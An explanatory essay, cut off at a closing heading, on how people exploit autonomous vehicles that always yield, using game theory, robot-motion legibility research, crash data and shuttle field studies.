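# How predictable an autonomous system should be when people can exploit its caution

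## Why a machine that always gives way can be exploited

An autonomous vehicle is a car, van or delivery robot whose software steers, accelerates and brakes. Most of these vehicles treat a pedestrian as an obstacle and either stop or plan a path around the person. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, attribute this to law and safety. They describe a common arrangement in which a low-level system halts the vehicle whenever its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, detects something within a short safety distance. A cautious default is a standing rule of this kind, under which a system gives way, stops or refuses when in doubt.

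Suppose a driverless car that always gives way is driving down a street without traffic lights, and somebody steps off the kerb. The car stops, the person crosses, and the passengers lose perhaps five seconds. This is safe because the car stops regardless of who the person is, who has priority, or why the person stepped out. But it also means that anyone can make the car stop at any time, even just out of impatience. One delay is trivial, but if somebody new steps out every five seconds, the car does not move at all.

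According to Camara and Fox, a vehicle that always yields would make no progress in a busy area if every pedestrian took every crossing it allowed. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. The result is for ideally selfish pedestrians, and real ones may be more patient or polite.

Other drivers can also exploit a car that always gives way. *How's how robocars might drive in the most chaotic of cities* discusses a set of driving rules under which a car asserts its right of way but yields as soon as someone refuses to grant it. The essay calls these rules reasonable but notes that drivers who learn of them can cut the car off without risk. The car's passengers then experience sudden stops, which may themselves be dangerous. Forcing a system to give way when it has priority, knowing that it avoids every conflict, is called bullying.

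### Legible, predictable and exploitable behaviour

Legibility and predictability are different properties, though everyday speech often blurs them. Behaviour is legible if an observer can quickly and correctly infer from it what the system intends to do. It is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the system's goal expects. The distinction comes from robotics. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines both properties mathematically and reports experiments showing that they can conflict.

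A machine's motion is legible if an observer can infer its goal from its action, and predictable if an observer who knows the goal can infer the action. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this difference to handwriting. People make some effort to write legibly when someone else has to read the page, but a friend who opened their diary would expect their usual careless handwriting. Similarly, a car at a crossing can be predictable without being legible. If it brakes as late as it safely can, a resident who knows that these cars stop won't be surprised, but a visitor may not know until the last moment whether it will stop. The visitor would know sooner if the car braked early and in a somewhat exaggerated way.

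*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) uses "predictability" in a second sense, to mean an observer's ability to guess correctly how a partly seen behaviour will continue. This is closer to the situation of a pedestrian, who sees a second or two of the car's approach and has to guess what it will do in the next few.

A system is exploitable if others can use its known behaviour to gain an advantage over it or its users. A machine that predictably gives way is exploitable because people can rely on it to yield. Predictability alone is not enough. A train is about as predictable as a vehicle can be, but nobody gains time by stepping in front of one, because people know it will not stop in time.

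### What people can know about the system

Somebody who meets an autonomous system may know that it is a machine, what rule it follows, or what it will do next, and can know any one of these without the others. A passer-by may recognise the sensors on a car's roof but not know how the software treats pedestrians. An engineer may have read all the code of a program that draws a random number before each decision and still be unable to say what the car will do this time. Anyone who sees a car braking hard knows that it is about to stop, even if a human is driving.

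Some people behave differently just because they know the other side is a machine. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) had 204 people play a single round of a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. If both cooperated, each got 70 points. If only one did, that player got 20 and the other got 100, and if neither did, both got nothing. Sixty-nine percent of participants who believed they faced a human cooperated, compared with 56 percent of those who knew they faced an AI. Distrust of machines does not explain the gap, because 67 percent of the first group expected the human to cooperate and 70 percent of the second expected the AI to. The AI copied the cooperation rates of human players, so participants were not responding to a machine that always cooperated either.

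The gap was much wider in a sequential game from the same study, in which the second player chose after learning that the first had cooperated. 75 percent of second players cooperated when the first player was a human, and 34 percent did when it was an AI. The payoffs differed from those of the simultaneous game, so the two are only loosely comparable, but the result suggests that people are more willing to take advantage of a machine when they are certain of its move.

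These participants lived in the United States. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the sequential game in Japan for *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*. There, 66 percent of second players cooperated with a human and 56 percent with an AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a simultaneous game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, 41 percent of Japanese players cooperated with a human and 42 percent with an AI. Readiness to treat machines worse than people is therefore not universal, and an explanation of exploitation that relies on it may not hold in every country.

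Knowing that a machine always gives way is a more reliable basis for exploiting it than feelings about machines, because it gives even people without such feelings a reason to push in. Ophelia Deroy, a philosopher and the senior author of the 2021 study, says in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that people will use a robot for their own ends if it is "cooperative no matter what". Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to work out exactly when doing so benefits them.

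### The game of chicken, counted in seconds

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each wants the other to yield, and both do worst if neither does. A pedestrian and a car that reach the same spot at the same moment are in a similar position. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) measures every outcome of such an encounter in seconds, including a collision, which is valued by how much time a person would give up to avoid it. The game then needs only two quantities. Whoever yields loses T seconds, and a collision counts as a loss of C seconds, where C is much larger than T. Whoever passes first loses nothing.

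| | Car yields | Car goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian waits** | Pedestrian loses T, car loses T | Pedestrian loses T, car loses 0 |
| **Pedestrian goes** | Pedestrian loses 0, car loses T | Pedestrian loses C, car loses C |

The car's losses are those of its passengers and operator. In the top left cell, both sides hesitate and lose time. For simplicity, both sides have the same C. A collision is usually far worse for the pedestrian, but this difference doesn't affect the calculation below, which uses only the pedestrian's losses.

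A player's best response is the choice that serves them best, given what the other player does. If the car yields, the pedestrian loses T by waiting and nothing by going, so going is the best response. If the car goes, the pedestrian loses T by waiting and C by going, so waiting is the best response. A pedestrian who knows that the car always yields needs to consider only the left-hand column, and does best by always going. The size of C makes no difference, because the car will never hit them.

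Now let the car go with probability g and yield the rest of the time. Waiting costs the pedestrian T whatever the car does. Going costs C with probability g and otherwise nothing, which makes gC on average. The pedestrian therefore does better to wait only when gC is greater than T, or

g > T/C.

Soni and Fox set the crash penalty, C, at 100 seconds in the software of a real, very slow vehicle. If T is 5 seconds, the threshold is 5/100, so waiting is worthwhile only if the car goes in more than 5 percent of encounters. They add that in real traffic one would expect people to value a collision at something like millions of seconds. If C is 1,000,000 seconds, about eleven and a half days, the threshold falls to five in a million.

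Human drivers are probably unpredictable enough to deter people from exploiting their caution. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) bases his account of crosswalks on the chance that a driver is drunk or not looking, which keeps pedestrians waiting even where they have priority. A careful autonomous vehicle removes this unintended deterrent.

The formula depends on the pedestrian's estimate of g, so it matters how the pedestrian forms that estimate. Somebody who has watched n cars stop without a failure can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. For a threshold of 5 percent, about 60 stops are enough, but a threshold of five in a million would take about 600,000, more than anyone will ever see. Pedestrians don't do this calculation, and they may come to trust the cars after a dozen crossings. But one who did reason strictly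 would need to know the rule and also believe that the sensors and brakes carry it out almost without fail, because a car designed always to yield may still hit somebody it has not detected.

The threshold also varies from person to person. If someone is late for a train and five seconds of waiting feels like twenty, it takes four times the risk to deter them.

### Mixed strategies, commitment and credible threats

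A mixed strategy is a rule that chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities, such as "go in 5 percent of encounters, otherwise yield". If the car goes with a probability of exactly T/C, the pedestrian has no reason to favour either choice, and by symmetry the same holds for the car when the pedestrian goes with that probability. When both do so, neither can improve its result by changing its own behaviour alone, which is called a Nash equilibrium. The table has two other equilibria, one in which the pedestrian goes and the car yields, and one in which the car goes and the pedestrian waits. The values in the table don't determine which of the three will occur, but if the car is publicly known to yield by default, the pedestrian goes and the car's passengers are always the ones delayed.

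Randomizing at T/C would not help the passengers, though. In this one-move game the car's average loss at the mixed equilibrium is still T, the same as if it always yielded, and with C at 100 seconds one encounter in 400 ends in a collision. The passengers gain only if the pedestrian learns beforehand that g is above the threshold, and waits. That requires commitment, which means binding oneself to a rule before the other side chooses, in a way the other side can see. A train is committed by its mass and braking distance, but a car that can stop has to be committed by its software, and pedestrians have to know that it is.

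The threat also has to be credible, meaning that pedestrians believe the car will carry it out at least sometimes. Once a person is standing in the road, the car loses T by stopping and the larger amount C by driving on, so stopping is the better choice whatever anyone announced earlier. Pedestrians can work this out, so an announcement alone will not deter them. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) reaches a related result for a game of many small moves, in which the best play for both sides includes some chance of a collision as long as they signal only through their positions.

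Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, model a cyclist meeting either an autonomous car or a human driver. They assume the autonomous car acts as safely as possible, so stopping is its best choice whatever the cyclist does, and a cyclist who recognises such a car always rides on. Against a human driver, the game has a mixed equilibrium in which the driver goes with probability 7/261, a little under 3 percent, and the cyclist yields about 94 percent of the time. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they assigned, but the cyclist, who never yields to a car that is certain to stop, nearly always yields to a driver who has a very small chance of not stopping.

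The obvious objection to supplying that chance on purpose is that the deterrent works only on people who weigh the risk. Small children, drunk people and people looking at their phones do not, so they would step out anyway and be the ones hit. Whoever sets g above zero in software has accepted this in advance, unlike a driver who fails to notice somebody.

### The possible answers

One option is to let the car keep yielding and have passengers accept slower trips. Cities may even welcome the result. Millard-Ball suggests that planners could create more streets for pedestrians and move drop-offs to the edge of busy districts.

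A manufacturer can also make the car drive more firmly, so that it takes gaps and its right of way sooner and people see early that it is going ahead. Such a car may still brake for everyone who steps out, in which case its firmness deters only people who don't test it. Randomizing goes further by giving the car a small probability of actually not yielding.

Retaliation penalizes the person who forced the stop in some way other than a collision. The same arithmetic applies, with the penalty in place of C. If forcing a stop saves a person 5 seconds, a penalty equivalent to losing 20 seconds deters them only if it follows more than a quarter of the time. The law can also change what people risk by forcing a stop, either by punishing those who obstruct the car or by setting how far the car may press forward among people.

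The remaining answer is for the operator to conceal that the vehicle is a machine, which rule it follows, or what it will do next. In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) place research on the "privacy" and "security" of a machine's plans alongside research on legibility, because both concern the intentions an observer infers from behaviour. They differ in whether the designer wants the observer to infer those intentions correctly.

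## Robot motion designed to be read, and motion designed to mislead

When a robot arm reaches for one of two bottles on a table, someone watching may try to guess which one it is going for. A designer who understands how people make that guess can make the motion readable, so that the watcher guesses correctly early on, or misleading, so that the watcher picks the wrong bottle.

### How a reach becomes readable

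Dragan and colleagues assume that people expect others to move efficiently, which psychologists call the principle of rational action. In their formulas, C(ξ) is the cost of a path ξ, low for an efficient path and high for a roundabout one. An observer who knows the goal expects the cheapest path to it, so predictability falls as the cost rises:

predictability(ξ) = exp(−C(ξ))

An observer who doesn't know the goal has to reason from the path to the goal. Suppose the hand has moved from its start S to some point Q. The observer then gives each possible goal G a probability:

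P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ exp(C*(S→G) − C*(Q→G)) · P(G)

C* is the lowest cost of any path between two points, and P(G) is how likely the goal seemed before the hand moved. A goal therefore becomes more probable the more the motion has reduced the cost of reaching it. The original formula also includes the cost of the path so far, but this is the same for every goal and cancels out.

Legibility is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal during the motion, with more weight on the early part:

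legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Here f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the whole motion, so a correct guess in the first second counts for more than one made just before the hand arrives.

Suppose both bottles are 40 cm ahead of the hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right, and the observer thinks them equally likely. For simplicity, let the cost be the length of the path in centimetres. The arm wants the right-hand bottle, and the straight path there is about 41 cm long. After 10 cm on that path, the hand is 10 cm closer to the right-hand bottle but also 8.5 cm closer to the left-hand one, and the observer gives the right-hand bottle a probability of 82 percent. If the hand first moves 10 cm directly to the right instead, it gets only about 1 cm closer to the right-hand bottle but 3.5 cm further from the left-hand one,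 and the probability rises to 99 percent. This path is 50 cm long in total, so it is less predictable than the straight one, but the observer knows sooner where it leads.

This is why a legible reach looks exaggerated. Robohub's *planning robot motions that humans can relate to* points out that exaggeration is one of the principles of Disney animation. Here it follows from the formula, so nobody has to add it by hand.

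Dragan and colleagues tested the distinction between predictable and legible motion with 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a human, a robot or a moving dot heading for one of two objects along either an efficient or an exaggerated path. To measure predictability, the researchers told participants the goal and asked how well the motion matched their expectations. To measure legibility, they asked participants to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal, and scored both speed and correctness. The efficient path was more predictable, and the exaggerated one was more legible.

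Exaggeration helps only up to a point. Ever larger detours score better under the formula alone, because a detour counts equally against both bottles and cancels out. A real observer, however, starts to wonder what the arm is doing. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore limits how far the motion may depart from what people expect. In its user studies, legibility rose within the limit, but beyond it the motion became confusing and people were less confident that they knew the robot's intent.

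These experiments measure only how well people guess, not whether that helps them. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) reports that when people worked with a robot on a physical task, predictable and legible motion improved their performance and made the collaboration more fluent, and people rated trust and comfort higher. She also extends the formulas to deception. In the example above, an arm that begins by moving 10 cm to the left will make the observer 99 percent confident that it is reaching for the bottle it will leave alone.

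### A friend and an enemy watching the same robot

A robot may have to inform one observer and mislead another at the same time. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) treats showing a goal and hiding it as separate, opposite problems. In *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019) look for a single course of action that shows the goal to one observer and hides it from the other. Their method depends on the two observers having different "sensors", a term that covers anything affecting what an observer can learn from an action, including background knowledge and earlier agreements.

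Their first example is a truck that has to deliver two packages. Four are available, two at factory A and two at factory B. The friend has a barcode database that shows which factory each package came from, but the enemy can't tell the packages apart. If the truck loads one package from each factory, neither observer knows which two it has. If it loads both from factory A, the friend knows exactly which two it has, but as far as the enemy can tell, they could be any of six possible pairs.

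A small example illustrates the method. A robot in the middle of a five-by-five grid is heading for the square two steps east. Both observers know only that its goal is two steps east, two steps west or two steps south. As in one of Kulkarni and colleagues' test problems, the enemy can detect only whether a move is horizontal or vertical, and the friend only whether it is "north or east" or "south or west".

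The robot could take two steps east. The enemy registers two horizontal moves, which rules out the southern goal but leaves the eastern and western ones. The friend registers two moves north or east, which fits only the eastern goal. The robot can do better with a small detour: east, north, south, east. After each move, each observer takes every square where they think the robot could have been, applies every move that fits what they registered, and keeps the resulting squares.

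| Robot's move | Enemy registers | Squares possible for the enemy | Friend registers | Squares possible for the friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | horizontal | 2 | north or east | 2 |
| North | vertical | 4 | north or east | 3 |
| South | vertical | 6 | south or west | 4 |
| East | horizontal | 9 | north or east | 3 |

The enemy's nine squares include all three goals, and the friend's three squares include only the eastern one. Kulkarni and colleagues score a plan by its goal difference. They subtract the number of goals left for the friend from the number left for the enemy, then divide by one less than the total number of goals. The direct route scores (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. The detour takes two extra moves but scores (3 − 1)/2 = 1, the highest possible value.

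If the goals are equally likely, an enemy left with at least k possible goals has at most a 1/k chance of naming the right one, while a friend left with at most j has at least a 1/j chance. On the grid, the enemy has a one in three chance and the friend knows the goal.

Kulkarni and colleagues find such plans in two ways. One program computes the best plan for a fixed number of steps, but it could not handle their three more complex types of problem. The other searches for any plan that meets chosen values of k and j. On the complex problems, each with five possible goals, its plans had an average goal difference of 0.24 to 0.36, so the enemy was left with only about one to one and a half more possible goals than the friend, even though the researchers had designed the sensors to favour the friend.

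The guarantee also assumes that the robot knows both observers' sensors and what both knew at the start. It assumes that the enemy only rules out goals that are impossible given the observations, and doesn't ask why the robot would take a longer route when a shorter one was available. An enemy who knew how the robot chose its routes might get a clue from the detour.

### What unexpected behaviour costs on the road

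Drivers behind an automated car constantly have to guess what it will do next. If the light is green and the lane looks clear, they expect it to keep going and have little time to react if it brakes.

The clearest case is Zoox, Amazon's self-driving car company. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated sudden braking by its vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), hard braking contributed to four collisions, three of which caused an injury. The injured included two motorcyclists who ran into the back of Zoox vehicles (Claims Journal, 2025). Zoox recalled the software in 258 vehicles and acknowledged that it "may have reacted over-cautiously".

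The recall notice from NHTSA (2025) gives two examples of possible triggers for the braking: a motorcyclist approaching quickly from behind, or a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk. In the second case, the cyclist may find the braking natural, but a rider behind the car may not have seen the cyclist. Caution towards one person can therefore endanger another who can't see the reason for it. But four collisions don't show how often this happens, and Zoox had already updated all the vehicles by November 2024.

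Older test data suggested that the problem was widespread. In *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, Goodall (2021) used reports from companies testing automated vehicles in California between 2014 and 2020. Other vehicles hit these cars from behind 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 for human drivers in a large US study that recorded ordinary driving. Part of the gap comes from where the companies tested, because human drivers in business and industrial areas had a rate of 7.6. Most of the crashes were minor.

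Goodall also separated cars that were moving when hit from cars that had stopped. For moving cars, the rates were 8.4 for automated vehicles and 6.5 for human drivers in business and industrial areas, a difference that was not statistically significant. For stopped cars, they were 8.9 and 1.8. He concludes that if the cars' behaviour contributes to these crashes, the more likely reason is where and when they stop, rather than how hard they brake. For example, a car that stops completely before turning right at a red light may surprise a driver who expects it to roll through. The comparison doesn't entirely rule out hard braking, though, because a car that brakes sharply to a stop and is hit a second later also counts as stopped. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) sorted 322 automated-vehicle crashes, and the vehicle in front was stationary in 105 of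 them and slowing down in 35.

More recent figures look much better for automated cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless taxis between 2021 and 2024. It counts only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. In two-vehicle crashes, other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 0.26 times per million miles, compared with 0.43 for human drivers in the same areas. The Waymo figure is based on 13 crashes, and the uncertainty is large enough that the true rates could be equal. Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind only 0.04 times per million miles, compared with 0.43 for human drivers.

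These rates can't be compared with Goodall's to measure progress, because he included crashes far too minor to report to the police. But they help to interpret a result from *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint that used a language model to sort crash reports from all US operators by type. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one.

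Such a lopsided ratio could mean that driverless cars rarely hit anyone, or that they brake in ways that get them hit. Jang finds no sign of the second explanation, since driverless cars were stationary in 52 percent of these crashes and human-driven ones in 65 percent. This is weak evidence because, as before, it doesn't show how abruptly the cars stopped. The rates from Teoh and colleagues are more informative. Waymo's cars hit others far less often than human drivers do, and there is no indication that others hit them more often, so good driving explains most of the imbalance, at least for Waymo.

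Crashes caused by giving way are a small part of the total. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 24 of those 48, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, where a human driver would normally have stopped too, and in six it was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. A car that is hard to read can clearly cause injuries, as happened in the Zoox collisions, but these figures don't suggest that a cautious car must often be hit from behind.

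### Everyone on the street sees the same car

A car could not normally use the method of Kulkarni and colleagues to reassure people who need to cross while leaving those who would exploit it in doubt. They note that there is nothing to balance if both observers have the same sensors. If the friend on the grid also registered only horizontal and vertical moves, both observers would be left with the same possible goals whatever route the robot took. This is the normal situation on a street. Two pedestrians on the same kerb see the same car slowing down at the same moment, so the car cannot brake in a way that only the honest one can see.

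Some people around a car have different information. Passengers may have a screen, the driver behind sees the brake lights, and another automated car might receive a radio message. These differences help when the person to be informed and the person to be misled are in different places, but they don't separate two people who are both standing in front of the car. Background knowledge might, since regulars can learn signals that strangers can't read. But those signals would inform residents, who have had the most practice at making the car stop, rather than visitors, who most need reassurance.

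The same person may need a car's caution one day and exploit it the next, so even a perfect sensor for good intentions could not permanently separate the people who need it from those who exploit it. A father crossing with a pushchair needs to know that the car will stop. The next morning, when he is alone and late for work, he can use the same knowledge to step out where the car has priority.

The pedestrian can also test the car, whereas the observers on the grid can only watch a robot whose goal stays the same whatever they do. The car's next move depends partly on the pedestrian, who can put a foot in the road and see how it responds. If the car always brakes, one such test reveals more than its motion had concealed. A pedestrian who guesses wrong may be hit, while an enemy who guesses wrong about a truck only fails to learn which packages it carries.

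The work on legible motion carries over better. The early, slightly exaggerated braking that helps a visitor at the kerb also helps the driver behind, because it gives them more time to react than a late, hard stop. The drawback is that someone who steps out just to make the car stop also finds out sooner that it worked, and is spared an anxious second in its path.

A car can adapt its motion to who has priority, even though it can't sort people by their intentions. It can slow down early and visibly at a marked crossing where the pedestrian has priority, and visibly hold its speed where the car has priority. Everybody can read both signals, but holding speed won't deter people who know that the car will brake for them anyway.

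## Pedestrians and drivers who test cautious vehicles

In 2016, Adam Millard-Ball, then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, predicted that pedestrians would step out in front of automated cars if they knew the cars would brake, and would come to dominate the streets of dense cities. Researchers have since studied how people behave around automated shuttles on real streets, in front of automated cars on virtual roads, and in games played for money against AI. In some of the games, many people exploited a cooperative machine. On the street, researchers who counted such cases found very few, and most of the people involved seemed curious about what the vehicle would do rather than in a hurry.

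### The model and its assumptions

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) models a pedestrian and a vehicle meeting at a crosswalk, where each can go or yield. The pedestrian most wants to cross immediately but would rather wait or take a detour than risk injury, and has far more to lose from a collision than anyone in the vehicle. The driver most wants to keep going but doesn't want to hit anyone.

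UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* describes a model of a game between a pedestrian and a car. The pedestrian yielded to an ordinary car but crossed in front of a self-driving one, which waited. The pedestrian's preferences were the same in both versions, and the only change was that the self-driving car removed the risk of a drunk or distracted driver.

Local custom also affects how people deal with human drivers. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* explains that stepping out is riskier where pedestrians normally wait, which gives them more reason to wait. In other places, drivers are used to yielding, for example to unpredictable tourists. This fits the earlier result that the game of chicken has more than one equilibrium. Local custom doesn't matter with a car that yields to everyone, because the car behaves the same way everywhere.

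Millard-Ball limits his prediction to places where speeds and sight lines leave the car enough distance to stop. A car that brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 5 metres from 30 km/h, even if it reacts instantly. Someone who steps out 10 metres ahead is therefore safe at the lower speed but not at the higher one, so the prediction applies mainly to slow, crowded streets.

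Some of the behaviour he predicts isn't bullying, because the pedestrian has priority. In a 1998 Swedish study, drivers gave way in only 5 percent of cases when a pedestrian was at a zebra crossing. A person who walks confidently onto a zebra crossing in front of an automated car is using a right that human drivers often ignore.

### Recognizing an automated car

The pedestrian in this model knows what kind of car is coming. Michieli and Badia, in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, state this assumption for their cyclist and justify it by saying that automated cars will probably look quite different from others.

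If all cars looked alike, people could go only by how common automated cars were. Suppose that a share p of cars drive themselves and always stop, and that human drivers fail to stop with probability h. The probability that the next car doesn't stop is then

g = (1 − p)h

In the earlier example, stepping out was worthwhile only if g was below five in a million. If one human driver in a thousand fails to stop, more than 99.5 percent of cars would have to be automated before stepping out in front of an unknown car was worthwhile. If people can recognize an automated car, the share of automated cars in traffic doesn't matter, because g is zero for that car.

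The share of self-driving cars may still matter on a busy road. In The Register's *Self-driving cars doomed to be bullied by pedestrians* (2016), Millard-Ball says that asserting one's right of way becomes worthwhile once there are enough self-driving cars on the street. One likely reason is that someone crossing several lanes passes in front of several cars, and a single human driver among them brings back the risk of being hit.

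### Three possible futures for cities

Pedestrians who exploit the caution of self-driving cars would make rides worse for passengers. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes Millard-Ball comparing the passengers' experience to driving down a street full of "unaccompanied five-year-old children".

He outlines three possible outcomes, which Scientific American summarizes. In the first, pedestrian supremacy, cars drop people off at the edge of town centres and they walk from there. In the second, the authorities keep traffic moving with fences, fines and rules that make pedestrians liable for most accidents. In the third, people keep driving themselves because a human driver gets through a crowd faster than a self-driving car, and they value the time saved more than being able to answer email on the way. This outcome would also weaken the case for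 pedestrian streets, which he says make sense only if most vehicles drive themselves.

Michieli and Badia test the second future by adding a fine to their game. In the original version, if the automated car stops, a cyclist gets 20 points for riding across and 3 for waiting. They then add a fine of 15 points that a cyclist who rides across is certain to receive, and raise the reward for waiting to 15 on the grounds that waiting is now the correct behaviour. With both changes, the cyclist waits and the car goes. The fine alone wouldn't produce this result, because it reduces the reward for riding across to 5 points, which is still more than 3. Without the higher reward for waiting, a fine would have to exceed 17 points to deter a cyclist who expects the car to stop, or 170 if the police caught only one cyclist in ten.

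Millard-Ball prefers the first future. He told The Register that self-driving cars would still be viable in cities, only slower, and that walking would become more attractive. Michieli and Badia's simulation gives his view some support on safety. Collisions became rarer as the share of automated cars grew, even though people crossed more boldly in front of them. The drop in collisions follows largely from the assumption that automated cars always stop.

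The benefit to cities depends on who exploits the caution and who is in the vehicle. Millard-Ball points out that automated cars could also cut in front of each other, since the other car will brake. This would make congestion worse without helping anyone on foot. If a pedestrian saves five seconds by delaying a car with one passenger for five seconds, the gain and the loss are equal, but 40 people on a bus would lose 200 seconds between them. A city that wants people to leave their cars at home therefore has a good reason to protect its buses from such delays.

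### Automated minibuses in La Rochelle and Trikala

Some of the most detailed street evidence comes from minibuses. *Automated Vehicles* (2018), a consultation paper by the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform in Britain, mentions a trial in which pedestrians knowingly obstructed automated minibuses once every three hours. *Evaluating Pedestrian Interaction Preferences with a Game Theoretic Autonomous Vehicle* (Camara, Dickinson and Fox, 2021) gives the same rate and adds that some pedestrians seemed to learn within a few days that the vehicles would stop for them.

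The origin of this figure is unclear. The Law Commissions credit a 2016 paper by Ruth Madigan and colleagues on public acceptance of such vehicles, while Camara and colleagues credit her group's later video analysis, which gives a different rate.

Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users*, studied driverless shuttles that the CityMobil2 project ran in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. The shuttles had no steering wheel and travelled at 7 to 14 km/h. The researchers watched about 23 hours of footage from cameras on one shuttle and sorted 516 interactions into five types.

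| What the other road user did | Trikala | La Rochelle |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed in front of the shuttle | 125 | 61 |
| Passed alongside it | 85 | 140 |
| Changed path as it approached | 36 | 27 |
| Stopped to let it pass | 22 | 15 |
| "Tested" it | 3 | 2 |

In Trikala, a teenage girl walking with a group stuck out her leg as the shuttle approached, and two men jumped in front of it on separate occasions to see if it would stop. In La Rochelle, two teenage boys ran back and forth in front of the shuttle, and a man who tested it appeared to be communicating with its operator.

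Madigan and colleagues put the rate at one test every 4.8 hours, but five cases are too few for a precise estimate. If such tests happen at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every two hours to one every fourteen, so the data don't rule out one every three. The paper does use the phrase "every three hours", but for near misses, and the phrase doesn't match its count of 14 near misses in 23 hours, which is one every hour and 40 minutes. Somebody may have confused near misses with tests, but the Law Commissions printed their figure before the video analysis came out, so that mistake can't fully explain the figure unless they had seen an early version.

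None of the people in these five cases seems to have been trying to save time. Anyone who was would more likely be among the 186 who crossed in front of the shuttle, some of whom sped up to get across first. But the footage can't show whether they did so because they expected it to stop. The analysis also doesn't compare the shuttle with a human-driven minibus on the same route, so it can't show whether people crossed in front of the shuttle unusually often.

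Thirty-seven people stopped to let the shuttle pass, over seven times as many as tested it. In Trikala, this happened more often than expected at zebra crossings, where pedestrians should have had priority. These pedestrians gave up a right of way that Millard-Ball expected them to assert.

The people in the footage may not have known what the shuttle would do. In Trikala it had priority at every intersection and didn't have to obey the traffic lights, and at one zebra crossing it didn't appear to come to a complete stop. Many of the people had probably encountered it only once or twice. Millard-Ball's prediction is about pedestrians who are sure the vehicle will yield, and many of these people had no reason to be sure of that.

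The trial therefore provides little evidence of how people will behave after a year of sharing a street with such vehicles. Madigan and colleagues suggest that testing may be fairly regular while the vehicles are new, and do not say what happens afterwards. People who test a shuttle out of curiosity should get bored once they know it stops, but this is also when people can start to rely on it stopping to save a few seconds.

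### Delays, pranks and protest

The consultation paper by the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission cites a list by the Transport Systems Catapult, a British research centre, of possible offences against automated vehicles. Some are pranks, such as playing chicken with the vehicle, overturning it or riding on the outside. The paper also describes a fear that groups of pedestrians might surround a vehicle and trap it.

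These acts rely on the same caution as stepping out to save time, but people get something different from them. The boys in La Rochelle gave up time, as does someone who blocks a robotaxi for ten minutes in protest. The protester would hardly be deterred by a car that took its turn a little sooner, and a small risk of injury might even make a prank more exciting. Passengers whose cars are surrounded by people trying to frighten them have worse things to worry about than the delay. A count of blocked vehicles that combines all these cases therefore can't confirm Millard-Ball's prediction.

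Most accounts of people taking advantage of automated vehicles don't include a count of incidents. Several organisations told the Law Commissions about pedestrians running in front of vehicles, or failing to give way so that a vehicle had trouble leaving a car park. In the United States, a report for the Minnesota Department of Transportation includes anecdotes about drivers aggressively following a slow automated shuttle and overtaking it at crosswalks. This is dangerous because the shuttle may have stopped for a person the driver behind can't see. But a driver might do the same behind any slow vehicle, without knowing or caring how its software treats other people. None of these accounts gives the number of hours or trips without an incident, so they can't show how common the behaviour is.

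A useful measure for robotaxis would be how often people force a car to stop when it has priority, as a share of their opportunities to do so, compared with the same figure for human drivers on the same streets. Operators' recordings could supply the robotaxi figure. Mileage is a poor substitute. In an editorial, Paul Hansen predicted that robotaxis would do fine in suburbs but lose the right of way to pedestrians in dense districts. Waymo's driverless taxis covered roughly 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, which shows that pedestrians haven't made the service impossible, but not how long its passengers had to wait. Waymo has since made its cars drive more assertively.

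Surveys are weak in a different way, because people may not behave as they predict. Some drivers in a London School of Economics survey expected to take advantage of automated cars, but they risked nothing by saying so, and few people had encountered one at the time. Hulse's *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing* combined a survey of 267 people about hypothetical encounters with observations of real ones around shuttle pods in London, because data on how people actually behave near automated vehicles were lacking.

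### Games for money

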